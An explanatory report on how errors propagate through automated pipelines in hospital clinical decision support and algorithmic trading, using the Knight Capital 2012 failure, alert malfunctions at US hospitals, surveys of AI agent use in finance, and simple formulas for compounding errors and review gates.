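# Error propagation and opaque real-time automation in clinical decision support and financial trading

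## How automated pipelines work in hospitals and in trading

An automated pipeline is a chain of software stages in which each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. Hospitals use pipelines to turn laboratory results and vital signs into warnings and suggested treatments. Trading firms use them to split one customer's instruction into hundreds of small orders spread over several exchanges. In both settings, data arrive faster than staff can read them, and delays can harm patients or lose money. Each stage normally treats its input as correct, so an error in one stage can pass into later stages and into action, which engineers call error propagation. A wrong number that enters early can therefore reach a patient or a market before anyone has looked at it.

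In hospitals, clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size.

### From a blood sample to a treatment order

For example, if a doctor on a medical ward suspects that a patient has an infection, a nurse might draw blood, label the tube and send it to the laboratory, where an analyser measures lactate, a substance that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The laboratory's software compares the value with preset limits and with the patient's earlier results. Many laboratories let the software release a value that passes without a technologist's review. A value that fails goes to a technologist, who can rerun the sample or ask for a new one.

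An interface program then copies the result into the patient's electronic record. It matches the patient's identity, translates the laboratory's code for the test into the record's code, and sometimes converts units. Nobody normally watches this step. The hospital's IT staff can repair a wrong translation, but only after somebody notices it.

A prediction model reads the lactate value from the record, along with temperature, heart rate, age and other entries, and computes a risk score for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. The model determines how much each entry counts and what to assume when one is missing. The clinician at the bedside sees the resulting score. The vendor or the hospital's informatics team can change the model or switch it off.

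Next, an alert rule compares the score with a threshold that a hospital committee may have chosen months earlier, and pages a nurse if the score is higher. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide to clinical AI for practising clinicians, describes a clinician who gets such an alert at two in the morning and has seconds to decide whether to believe it. The patient has no fever and seems well, and the software has already produced three sepsis alerts that shift.

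If the clinician believes the alert, the record system opens an order set, a prepared bundle of tests, fluids and antibiotics with the usual doses filled in. The clinician edits and signs it, a pharmacist checks the prescription, and the nurse who gives the drug can still refuse. Most of these people act late in the process, and they all read the same record. If the interface program filed another patient's lactate result in that record, they would all check the treatment against the same wrong value.

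### From a customer's order to a trade

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares of a company by the end of the day. The broker's system runs automatic checks called pre-trade controls. These compare the order's size, price and value with preset limits and can block it before it reaches the market. A trader or risk officer can review a blocked order and release or cancel it.

Sending a large buy order all at once would push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits it into small "child" orders of perhaps a few hundred shares. A human trader chooses the algorithm and its settings, such as the finishing time. The algorithm then sets the size, price and timing of each child order, often by following the volume that the market usually trades at that hour. A router picks a trading venue for each child order by comparing prices, fees and the chance of finding a seller,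 and the exchange's computer matches the order, often in less than a thousandth of a second. No person reads a child order before it trades, but the trader can pause the algorithm, and exchange staff can halt trading or, in some cases, cancel trades afterwards.

The algorithm receives a report of each purchase, subtracts the amount bought from the total, and calculates the next child order. If it fails to count its purchases, it keeps buying. A fault of this kind cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

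European law counts only some steps in this chain as algorithmic trading. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog on financial regulation, the EU's main securities-market directive, MiFID II, classifies trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order for a purpose other than routing it or processing the trade afterwards. Human intervention along the way does not change the classification. In the pension fund's case, splitting the order qualifies. A router that only picks the venue would not, although a fault in it can still send orders to the wrong place.

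### What the accuracy figures mean

Vendors and hospitals describe an alert with a handful of figures that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert catches. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it correctly stays quiet. A nurse holding a pager needs a different figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how common the condition is:

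PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alert catches 40 of them and also fires for 95 of the other 950. That means 40 of 135 alerts are correct, a PPV of about 30%. If the same software is used on a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the PPV drops to about 7%.

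Publications most often report a model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, it does not show how many alerts a ward will get at the threshold the hospital chose. It also does not measure calibration, such as whether about 20 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% fall ill. Halving every risk the model predicts would leave its AUROC unchanged. Abdelqader and colleagues caution buyers that an AUROC of 0.85 is less impressive if the existing score reaches 0.83 and is free.

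The same arithmetic applies to a pre-trade control. Erroneous orders are very rare among the orders a firm sends, so if a control is even slightly too strict, most of the orders it blocks will be good ones, and traders will press for looser limits.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who must check it cannot tell why it produced an output or whether the output is right. Opacity has three sources, and fixing one may not help with the others.

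One cause of opacity is secrecy, when a vendor withholds the model, its training data or its test results. Abdelqader and colleagues write that few clinicians have seen the validation data for the tools they use, and that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. Financial firms buy on similar terms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) covers a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. In that survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had built themselves, and 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts for the outside systems that mattered most to their business. A buyer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a contract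 that requires the vendor to disclose what it would otherwise withhold.

An automated system can be hard to understand even when its workings are fully disclosed. A deep-learning model builds its own features from raw images or text, and a complete list of its numerical weights does not show a radiologist why it flagged a particular scan. In trading, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, similarly reports that firms cannot reliably anticipate what more autonomous AI systems will produce, and struggle to validate and set limits on such systems in markets where economic relationships change quickly.

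An automated system that runs on a simple, published rule can still be hard to follow if it acts too quickly or too often. No trader can follow ten thousand child orders as they go out, even though any trader could understand the ten lines of code that split the original order. A nurse who gets a page every half hour has much the same problem, since each alert might make sense on inspection but there is no time to inspect it. In these settings, attaching an explanation to every output may make matters worse by giving people more to read.

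### Why small errors become dangerous

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of why such systems fail in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He sorted systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to stop or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact simply, while a university has complex interactions but enough slack that a cancelled lecture can wait a week.

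A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that serious accidents there are "normal" because the design will eventually produce them, however careful the staff. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, and the operators took the dark light as evidence that it had shut. The stuck valve and the misleading light were small faults, but together they created a problem that nobody in the room understood in time.

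Both pipelines above can show interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity arises when, for example, a laboratory changes the code for a test. It may not know that a sepsis model reads that code, and the model may fill the gap with a normal value and go on producing plausible scores. Tight coupling arises when a child order trades before anyone could read it. When a system has both properties, an error violates an assumption that another team made, and its effects arrive before anyone has traced their source. Slack normally interrupts this sequence. The pharmacist's queue delays treatment, but it also gives someone a chance to notice a tenfold overdose, so a hospital that automates the queue away loses a safeguard it may never have listed as one.

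Perrow's theory has well-known weaknesses. He offered no measure of complexity or coupling, so it is easier to classify a system after an accident than before one. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and described organisations that ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. The theory therefore predicts accidents poorly, but it is useful for deciding where to look for risks. It also implies that safeguards can add new risks, because each safety device is another part that can interact with the rest.

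### Where the two sectors differ

Trading pipelines are more tightly coupled than hospital ones. Trading software acts in fractions of a second, usually without human approval for each order. If a firm buys the wrong shares, though, its records of cash and holdings show the loss within hours. Smaller errors can be harder to notice, and an algorithm that pays 0.01% too much on every purchase may run for months before anyone asks why.

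CDS usually advises a person, which leaves time for a second look, but its errors are much harder to see afterwards. A patient who dies of sepsis after the software gave a low score was gravely ill anyway, and the chart shows what the clinician did but seldom what the clinician would have done without the score. No end-of-day account reveals the mistake. A hospital may therefore first have to find out that anything went wrong, whereas a trading firm's problem is mostly to stop in time. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Abdelqader and colleagues describe it as spread over the vendor, the hospital and the clinician, with the clinician answerable both for following a recommendation and for overriding it.

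### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Much of this automation is older than the current wave of AI. An execution algorithm may follow a fixed schedule, and an alert may apply one rule to one laboratory value. Agents, which are systems that plan and take several steps towards a goal, are newer. They are typically built on large language models, which are trained on text and can write and carry out instructions.

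The best figures for finance come from the Bank of England and the FCA, whose fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports. The 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire gave details of their agents, and a firm could report several kinds at once:

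| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agent in use | 80% |
| Supporting a human decision | 80% |
| Executing actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Acting alone except where certain actions need human approval | 22% |
| Broad autonomy with little real-time human involvement | 2% |
| Executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the coming year | at most 9% for any one of these |

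For pipelines, the 46% deserves as much attention as the 2% that press coverage focused on, because an agent acting within preset rules still takes actions, and the outcome depends on whether the people who wrote the rules anticipated the case. The figures are self-reported, and Legal 500 cautions that they describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

In trading, the Bank of England found that firms used AI with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). Human traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect that to last, though they have an interest in that outcome.

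Hong Kong may be somewhat further along. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用* reports that the city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. The survey found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, in some cases for trading-related work. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵* covers a separate study by a Hong Kong research institute, which put current use at only 13%, mostly in internal workflows. The figures may differ because the regulator surveyed large groups.

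Surveys of regulated firms don't cover people who trade outside them. In the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building a system in which a language model reads the news, estimates probabilities and trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. One anecdote is little evidence of how common such systems are, but it does show how easy they have become to build. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings.

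The evidence for hospitals is descriptive. Abdelqader and colleagues wrote a guide for clinicians, not a survey, so their account is more reliable on which kinds of AI hospitals use than on how many hospitals use them. Prediction tools are well established, and hundreds of US hospitals have installed one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model. Imaging software moves suspected emergencies up the radiologist's list. Abdelqader and colleagues judge that ambient scribes, language-model tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct, have grown fastest recently. Conversational systems that diagnose have done well in research using simulated consultations, not in routine care. The guide lists autonomous diagnosis and prescribing among the uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance.

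In both sectors, language models mostly write and summarise while people or older software act, but the models' output can still influence those actions. A scribe's draft becomes part of the record once the doctor signs it, and a colleague may later take an invented symptom there as fact, or a risk model may use it as input. A research tool that scores news articles becomes part of a trading pipeline as soon as someone connects its scores to an execution algorithm, even if the firm still classifies it as research.

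## Tracing one error from its source to its harm

An error trace reconstructs the path from a fault to the harm it caused. It identifies the source, each stage that passed the error on, the signals that people missed, and the point where a wrong value led to an action. Investigators usually work backwards from the stage that acted, such as the router that sent an unwanted order, and compare what it received with what it should have received. If the input was wrong, they move back one stage and compare again. The source is the stage that received correct input and produced wrong output.

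In the earlier example of a lactate result filed in the wrong patient's record, the antibiotics match the alert, the alert matches the risk score, and the score matches the recorded value. The error began in the interface program, the only step that received a correct result and passed on a wrong one.

This comparison locates the error. To explain it, investigators also need the history of each stage, including who changed it and what they assumed about the stages around it, because a stage may fail years after the change that broke it. Almost any odd log entry looks like a missed warning to someone who knows the outcome, so a fair test is whether the signal existed before the harm and reached somebody who could have acted on it.

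### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, including trades for itself and its customers. Most of the public detail about its failure comes from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), settled its case against the firm, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC wrote the order to establish which rules Knight had broken, so the order covers missing controls thoroughly but gives few reasons for what individual employees did.

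Knight's automated router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from the firm's other systems and sent "child" orders to exchanges and other venues. On the morning of 1 August, 212 small orders from retail customers reached the faulty part of SMARS. The SEC found nothing wrong with those orders, so the error began inside the router.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program to use it in another application, and no one tested Power Peg again. After the move, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on, but it stayed off for seven years.

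In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Its developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg, so that "yes" would activate the new code instead. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

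Either mistake alone would probably have done little damage. The eighth server would have handled the orders in an outdated way and then stopped if its counter had worked, and no order could have reached the broken function if all eight servers had been running the new code. Tracing the error only to the technician's slip would therefore miss the broken counter, and a firm that corrected only its installation procedure would still have untested code on its servers.

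The first signal was a series of automated e-mails from an internal system to a group of Knight staff. Orders from customers who wanted to trade before the market opened triggered these e-mails from about 8:01 a.m. The e-mails named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", which identified the faulty function almost an hour and a half before it did any harm. The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

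When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. On average, each customer order led to roughly 19,000 trades of about 100 shares each, so few of the trades would have looked strange on their own.

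Knight's checks either screened orders before they reached the fault or did not cover it. Several systems screened orders before they reached SMARS, and none compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A price cap kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 had. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced.

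Senior staff saw positions growing in that account when the market opened. Their main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports under heavy volume. The holding account normally contained positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

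Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault and often the right one, but here it spread the fault to those seven servers. Orders carrying the flag were still arriving, and the old code ran Power Peg in response to the flag.

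By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got better prices than they would have otherwise, and some got worse. Even so, the fault stayed within one firm's systems, whereas in the Flash Crash of 2010 many firms' algorithms reacted to one another.

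Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to the market. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the e-mails could have averted the losses. Both judgements come with hindsight, but checking eight servers again takes so little work that the case for the double-check is hard to dispute. Automatic limits on the firm's total exposure would also have cut the trading short, whatever its cause.

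### Four faulty alerts at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and interview its developers.

One of the alerts concerned amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The software suggested that the doctor order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no test result from the past year. The alert's rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009, the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

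The effect was invisible at first. Patients already on amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. Patients who started the drug later had code 7099, but they did not need an alert for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some of the earlier patients came off the drug and new patients started it under the new code. In February 2013, Adam Wright, one of the researchers, was demonstrating the system and happened to choose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, about 39 months after the code had changed.

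The error began with the change in the drug dictionary. The patient's medication list passed on the new code correctly, but the rule found no match, so the doctor saw no reminder and perhaps ordered no test. Some doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder, and the alert logs do not show how many.

The discovery led the researchers to review the firing history of all 201 active alerts. Their four cases differ widely in how long they lasted:

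| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | How it came to light | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed, but the rule did not | About 39 months | The alert failed in a demonstration | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two empty conditions to the rule | 850 days | Researchers saw a gap in the alert's history | 176,708 alerts missed |
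| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade changed how reminders worked | A few days | Many users reported it immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

The researchers estimated the effects with a statistical model of how many alerts would have fired without the fault. The figures are numbers of alerts. The number of patients is much smaller because one patient can set off the same alert several times in a single visit.

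The lead alert was the hardest to trace. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status to a rule about two-year-olds, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert stopped appearing. The hospital engineers' manual change log had no entry for this rule after 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. Someone had later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the alert had resumed in 2011. The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

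The other two faults were obvious. Before the upgrade, programmers had tidied the code that processed reminders, without intending to change what it did. Afterwards, reminders for mammograms and Pap smears appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the antiplatelet case, a server restart caused the outside service to report that the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin, contained no drugs. The alert to prescribe an antiplatelet drug then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. The alert's rule was correct. The fault was elsewhere, and the hospital's teams took almost three weeks to find and fix it.

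### Nine errors over how patients take a drug

A code can also mislead when it stays the same but covers more than whoever wrote the rule had in mind. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine such cases from several US healthcare organisations. In each, the software mishandled a drug's route, meaning whether the patient swallows it, injects it or applies it to one part of the body.

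One alert suggested treatment to smokers who were not yet receiving help to quit. Its list of existing treatments included varenicline, which was then a pill for people giving up smoking. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database automatically added the spray to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered the problem after he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and checked his organisation's lists.

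Two other cases led to missing alerts. Systems at more than one organisation counted timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, as a beta-blocker, which suppressed alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients. Another alert, for patients on two blood thinners at once, did not fire when one was a pill and the other an injection.

In the remaining six cases, software flagged patients who used eye drops, creams or joint injections as if the drug were circulating through the whole body. One tool, built to find older adults on several blood-pressure drugs for a clinical trial, picked out people who were treating hair loss. Comments that clinicians typed when dismissing alerts, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", revealed three of the six. The series does not report how long the faults lasted. It does suggest that clinicians reliably object to clearly wrong alerts, but that finding a missing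 alert can depend on luck.

None of the hospital traces ends with an injured patient. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites and considered sorting them by clinical impact, but had too little data. A legal analysis by Prictor (2022), *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, follows an error all the way to harm in a hypothetical case. A database lists drugs that block both alpha and beta receptors in a separate category, and a software engineer wrongly assumes that they also appear under beta-blockers. The software recommends a beta-blocker for a heart patient who already takes one, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later. The scenario draws on a case report by Stone (2017), *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system*, which linked two real incidents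 to outside systems that fed data into the software.

### How errors get past the next stage

Five mechanisms recur in these cases: a shared code changes meaning, data become outdated, feedback between stages is lost, wrong output looks plausible, and an attempted repair makes the problem worse.

Knight's flag and Brigham's amiodarone code are both shared codes whose meaning changed for one stage but not for another. In hospitals, the pharmacy and the laboratory often control the codes that alert rules depend on, and they change them for good reasons of their own. Changing a code silences the alert if the code identifies patients who need it, as amiodarone's did, and makes the alert fire too often if the code identifies patients who don't. One of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected began when a laboratory renamed its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert then recommended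 the test for patients who had just had it. A changed unit can do similar damage, as when a record system began to store weights in kilograms while its rules were still written for pounds.

Data can go stale even if every code keeps its meaning. In October 2011, Knight used artificial data in a weekend disaster recovery test. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm tightened the system involved and added the test data to a checklist, but a different system failed ten months later. According to the SEC, Knight had not asked more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

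In hospitals, stale data is often a rule that refers to something that no longer exists. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined alerts at Oregon Health and Science University. One alert reminded staff to record the height of cancer patients, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing in 2014 because its target department no longer existed in the record system.

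A stage that acts repeatedly needs feedback on what its earlier actions achieved. SMARS lost this feedback first when Knight moved the counter and again when another system did not notify it that the orders were complete. Lost feedback can also stop a system from acting. One hospital in the collection of 68 sent its imaging orders to an outside service that assessed whether each scan was appropriate. For four days, the service's replies did not reach the record system, and alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring detected the problem. Feedback between people can fail as well. At Brigham, clinicians often knew that an alert was faulty, while the software developers and the managers responsible for patient safety mostly did not.

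Wrong output passes easily if it has the form that the next stage expects. Brigham's drug-classification service returned an empty antiplatelet class when an error message would have been safer. Knight's child orders were valid orders. Prictor recounts that the largest acute care hospital in Korea introduced software to block dangerous doses of high-risk drugs, but a programming error let through nine orders above the maximum dose. A clinician who relied on the software could have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the dose was safe.

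Repairs and clean-ups are risky because they change a system that people only partly understand. Knight's rollback is the clearest case. Before restoring an old version, engineers have to check which inputs it will now receive, and stopping the system is safer until they know. Routine maintenance can also have unexpected effects. At a hospital in Oregon, someone added drugs to the list that switches off an alert for heart patients, which should have reduced the number of alerts. The number at least doubled from the day of the change, and the hospital's pharmacy informatics staff could not explain why.

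### Acting too much and falling silent

A silent failure is a malfunction that produces no error message and leaves outputs looking normal. At Brigham, two silent alert failures lasted 39 and 28 months, while two that produced unwanted alerts lasted a few days and 19 days. Four cases prove little, but the gap is easy to explain. People can complain when unwanted alerts interrupt them, but nothing prompts them to report an alert that never appears.

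Of the 68 malfunctions in the collection, 33 were alerts that fired when they should not have and 18 were alerts that failed to fire. The collection undercounts missing alerts because users reported 37 of the malfunctions, and Wright and colleagues note that users are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. The counts therefore do not show that wrong alerts are more common.

The harm also builds up at different speeds. Knight's losses came from 45 minutes of trading, so every minute before the shutdown mattered. For 850 days, the lead alert missed about 208 reminders a day, few enough to escape notice in a large hospital. A fault can also continue after people notice it. Knight's staff saw the positions pile up from the opening bell, and Brigham's users complained about the antiplatelet alert almost at once, but both faults continued while people searched for the cause.

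A silent failure can lead to excessive output, and the reverse can also happen. Knight's disaster began silently, with a broken counter that went unused for seven years until an order reached it. In a hospital, hundreds of thousands of false alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts because there are so many and so few are correct. A clinician may then dismiss a correct alert out of habit, with the same result for the patient as no alert.

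Someone who has to approve such a system needs to know what would stop a stage that acts, and who would notice if a stage that only warns never warned again. At Brigham, a researcher who happened to be giving a demonstration noticed that the thyroid alert had stopped.

### How often such faults occur

Case reports show that a fault is possible and how it spread, but not how often such faults occur, because they leave out the systems that worked and the faults that nobody found. The Knight case is famous because the loss was enormous. A broker that finds a server that missed an update before the market opens has little reason to publicize it, and the SEC's order does not indicate how many other firms had obsolete code on their routers.

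Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, to look beyond Brigham. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind, and 19 said they had them at least once a year. None was totally confident that existing procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users. The researchers recruited through a professional mailing list and call the sample unrepresentative. People with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. But 24 of the 29 said they learned of malfunctions from users, so they probably missed many silent ones.

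The Oregon study comes closer to a malfunction rate because it began with every locally built alert still active at one hospital, not with known failures. Kassakian and colleagues reviewed the history of 226 alerts in a commercial record system, covering 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month). They found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because each edit to a rule had overwritten the previous version. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions.

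A hospital with 200 alerts accumulates 2,400 alert-months a year, so at a rate of four malfunctions per 8,300 alert-months it would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year. If all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions too, it would have about 3.8. Even that may be too low, because the researchers looked for changes in how often an alert fired, and a rule that was wrong from its first day shows no change. In the collection of 68 malfunctions, 37 were present from the rule's first day.

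These rates come from a single hospital and from data about a decade old, but the problem persists. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) were still developing a method to find and fix faulty alerts in a large US health system. If a hospital has never found a silent alert, its checks are probably missing them.

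## Calculating how errors compound

The fault rates above are for single alerts. Whoever approves a pipeline also needs to know how often a case passes every stage without an error. A few short formulas give a first estimate, based on assumptions that a hospital or trading firm can check.

### A chain without checks

Suppose a pipeline has n stages, and each makes an error in a share p of cases. If the errors are independent, so that an error at one stage makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a clean run is:

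P(clean) = (1 − p)^n

If five stages each err independently in 5% of cases, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 cases, about 226 contain at least one error, even though each stage is 95% accurate when a team tests it alone.

Long chains need very reliable stages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work through many steps, calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells such agents, gives a 36.6% chance for 100 steps. For 99% of cases to pass through five stages without error, each stage needs an error rate of about 0.2%.

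*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula's two assumptions: the steps fail independently, and the final answer is right only if every step is right. The second assumption is often too strict for a pipeline that ends in an action. For example, a slightly wrong heart rate may leave a sepsis score on the same side of the alert threshold, so the patient gets the same treatment. The formula counts cases that contain an error, which can be many more than the cases in which an error changes the action.

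### Adding gates

A gate is a check between two stages that can block, correct or escalate an output. It may be a fixed rule, a second model or a human reviewer. If a gate after each stage catches a share c of that stage's errors, the rest get through, and the formula becomes:

P(clean) = [1 − p(1 − c)]^n

Gates that catch 80% of errors reduce the 5% error rate to 1%, and the chance of a clean run rises to 95%.

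That figure depends on the gates detecting errors that the stages missed. Suppose half of each stage's errors come from wrong entries in the patient's record, and the gate reads the same record. The gate then catches none of those errors and 80% of the rest, or 40% overall. The clinician, pharmacist and nurse failed in the same way when they all checked a treatment against another patient's lactate result.

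| Five stages, each with a 5% error rate | Errors that get past each stage | Clean runs | Cases with an error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 5% | 77% | 226 |
| Gates that catch 80% | 1% | 95% | 49 |
| Gates with shared blind spots, catching 40% | 3% | 86% | 141 |

Gates also stop some correct outputs, and those mistakes compound too. Five gates that each wrongly stop 2% of correct outputs would hold up nearly 10% of cases that contain no errors.

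Stages seldom have equal error rates, and the overall figure doesn't show which one is weak. Four stages that each err in 1% of cases and a fifth that errs in 20% also give 77% clean runs. A single 80% gate after the weak stage raises that to 92%, whereas a single gate in the pipeline of equal stages raises it to only 81%. A team that can add only one gate should therefore measure every stage's error rate before deciding where to put it.

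A team can measure a gate's catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the gate stops. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies this method to six language models that judge whether another model's actions in a patient record were safe. It plants eight types of clinical error, ranks them by potential harm, and compares the judges with a rule-based checker. The ranking matters because a gate that catches 80% of all errors might still miss most of the dangerous ones.

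### Errors that return as new input

The formulas so far describe a pipeline that runs in one direction. In a feedback loop, part of an error comes back as input and causes more error. If the original error is e and a fraction g returns each time, the total is:

e + eg + eg² + eg³ + … = e ÷ (1 − g)

If a fraction g of an error returns each time, a 2% error grows to a total of 4% when g is 0.5 and 20% when g is 0.9. Small changes in g have large effects when g is close to 1, so raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 40%. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

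A strong loop also takes longer to show its full effect. At g = 0.5, the error reaches 94% of its final size within four rounds. At g = 0.9, the error is only 13% after ten rounds, about two-thirds of its final 20%, so a short pilot would understate the final error.

The formula assumes that g stays constant, which cannot hold for long in a fast-growing loop. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, a trading firm runs out of money, and someone eventually notices the problem. Feedback can also reduce errors, which corresponds to a negative g. With g = −0.5, a 2% error shrinks to about 1.3%. An execution algorithm corrects itself this way when it subtracts its purchases from the remaining order, but Knight's router had lost this kind of feedback.

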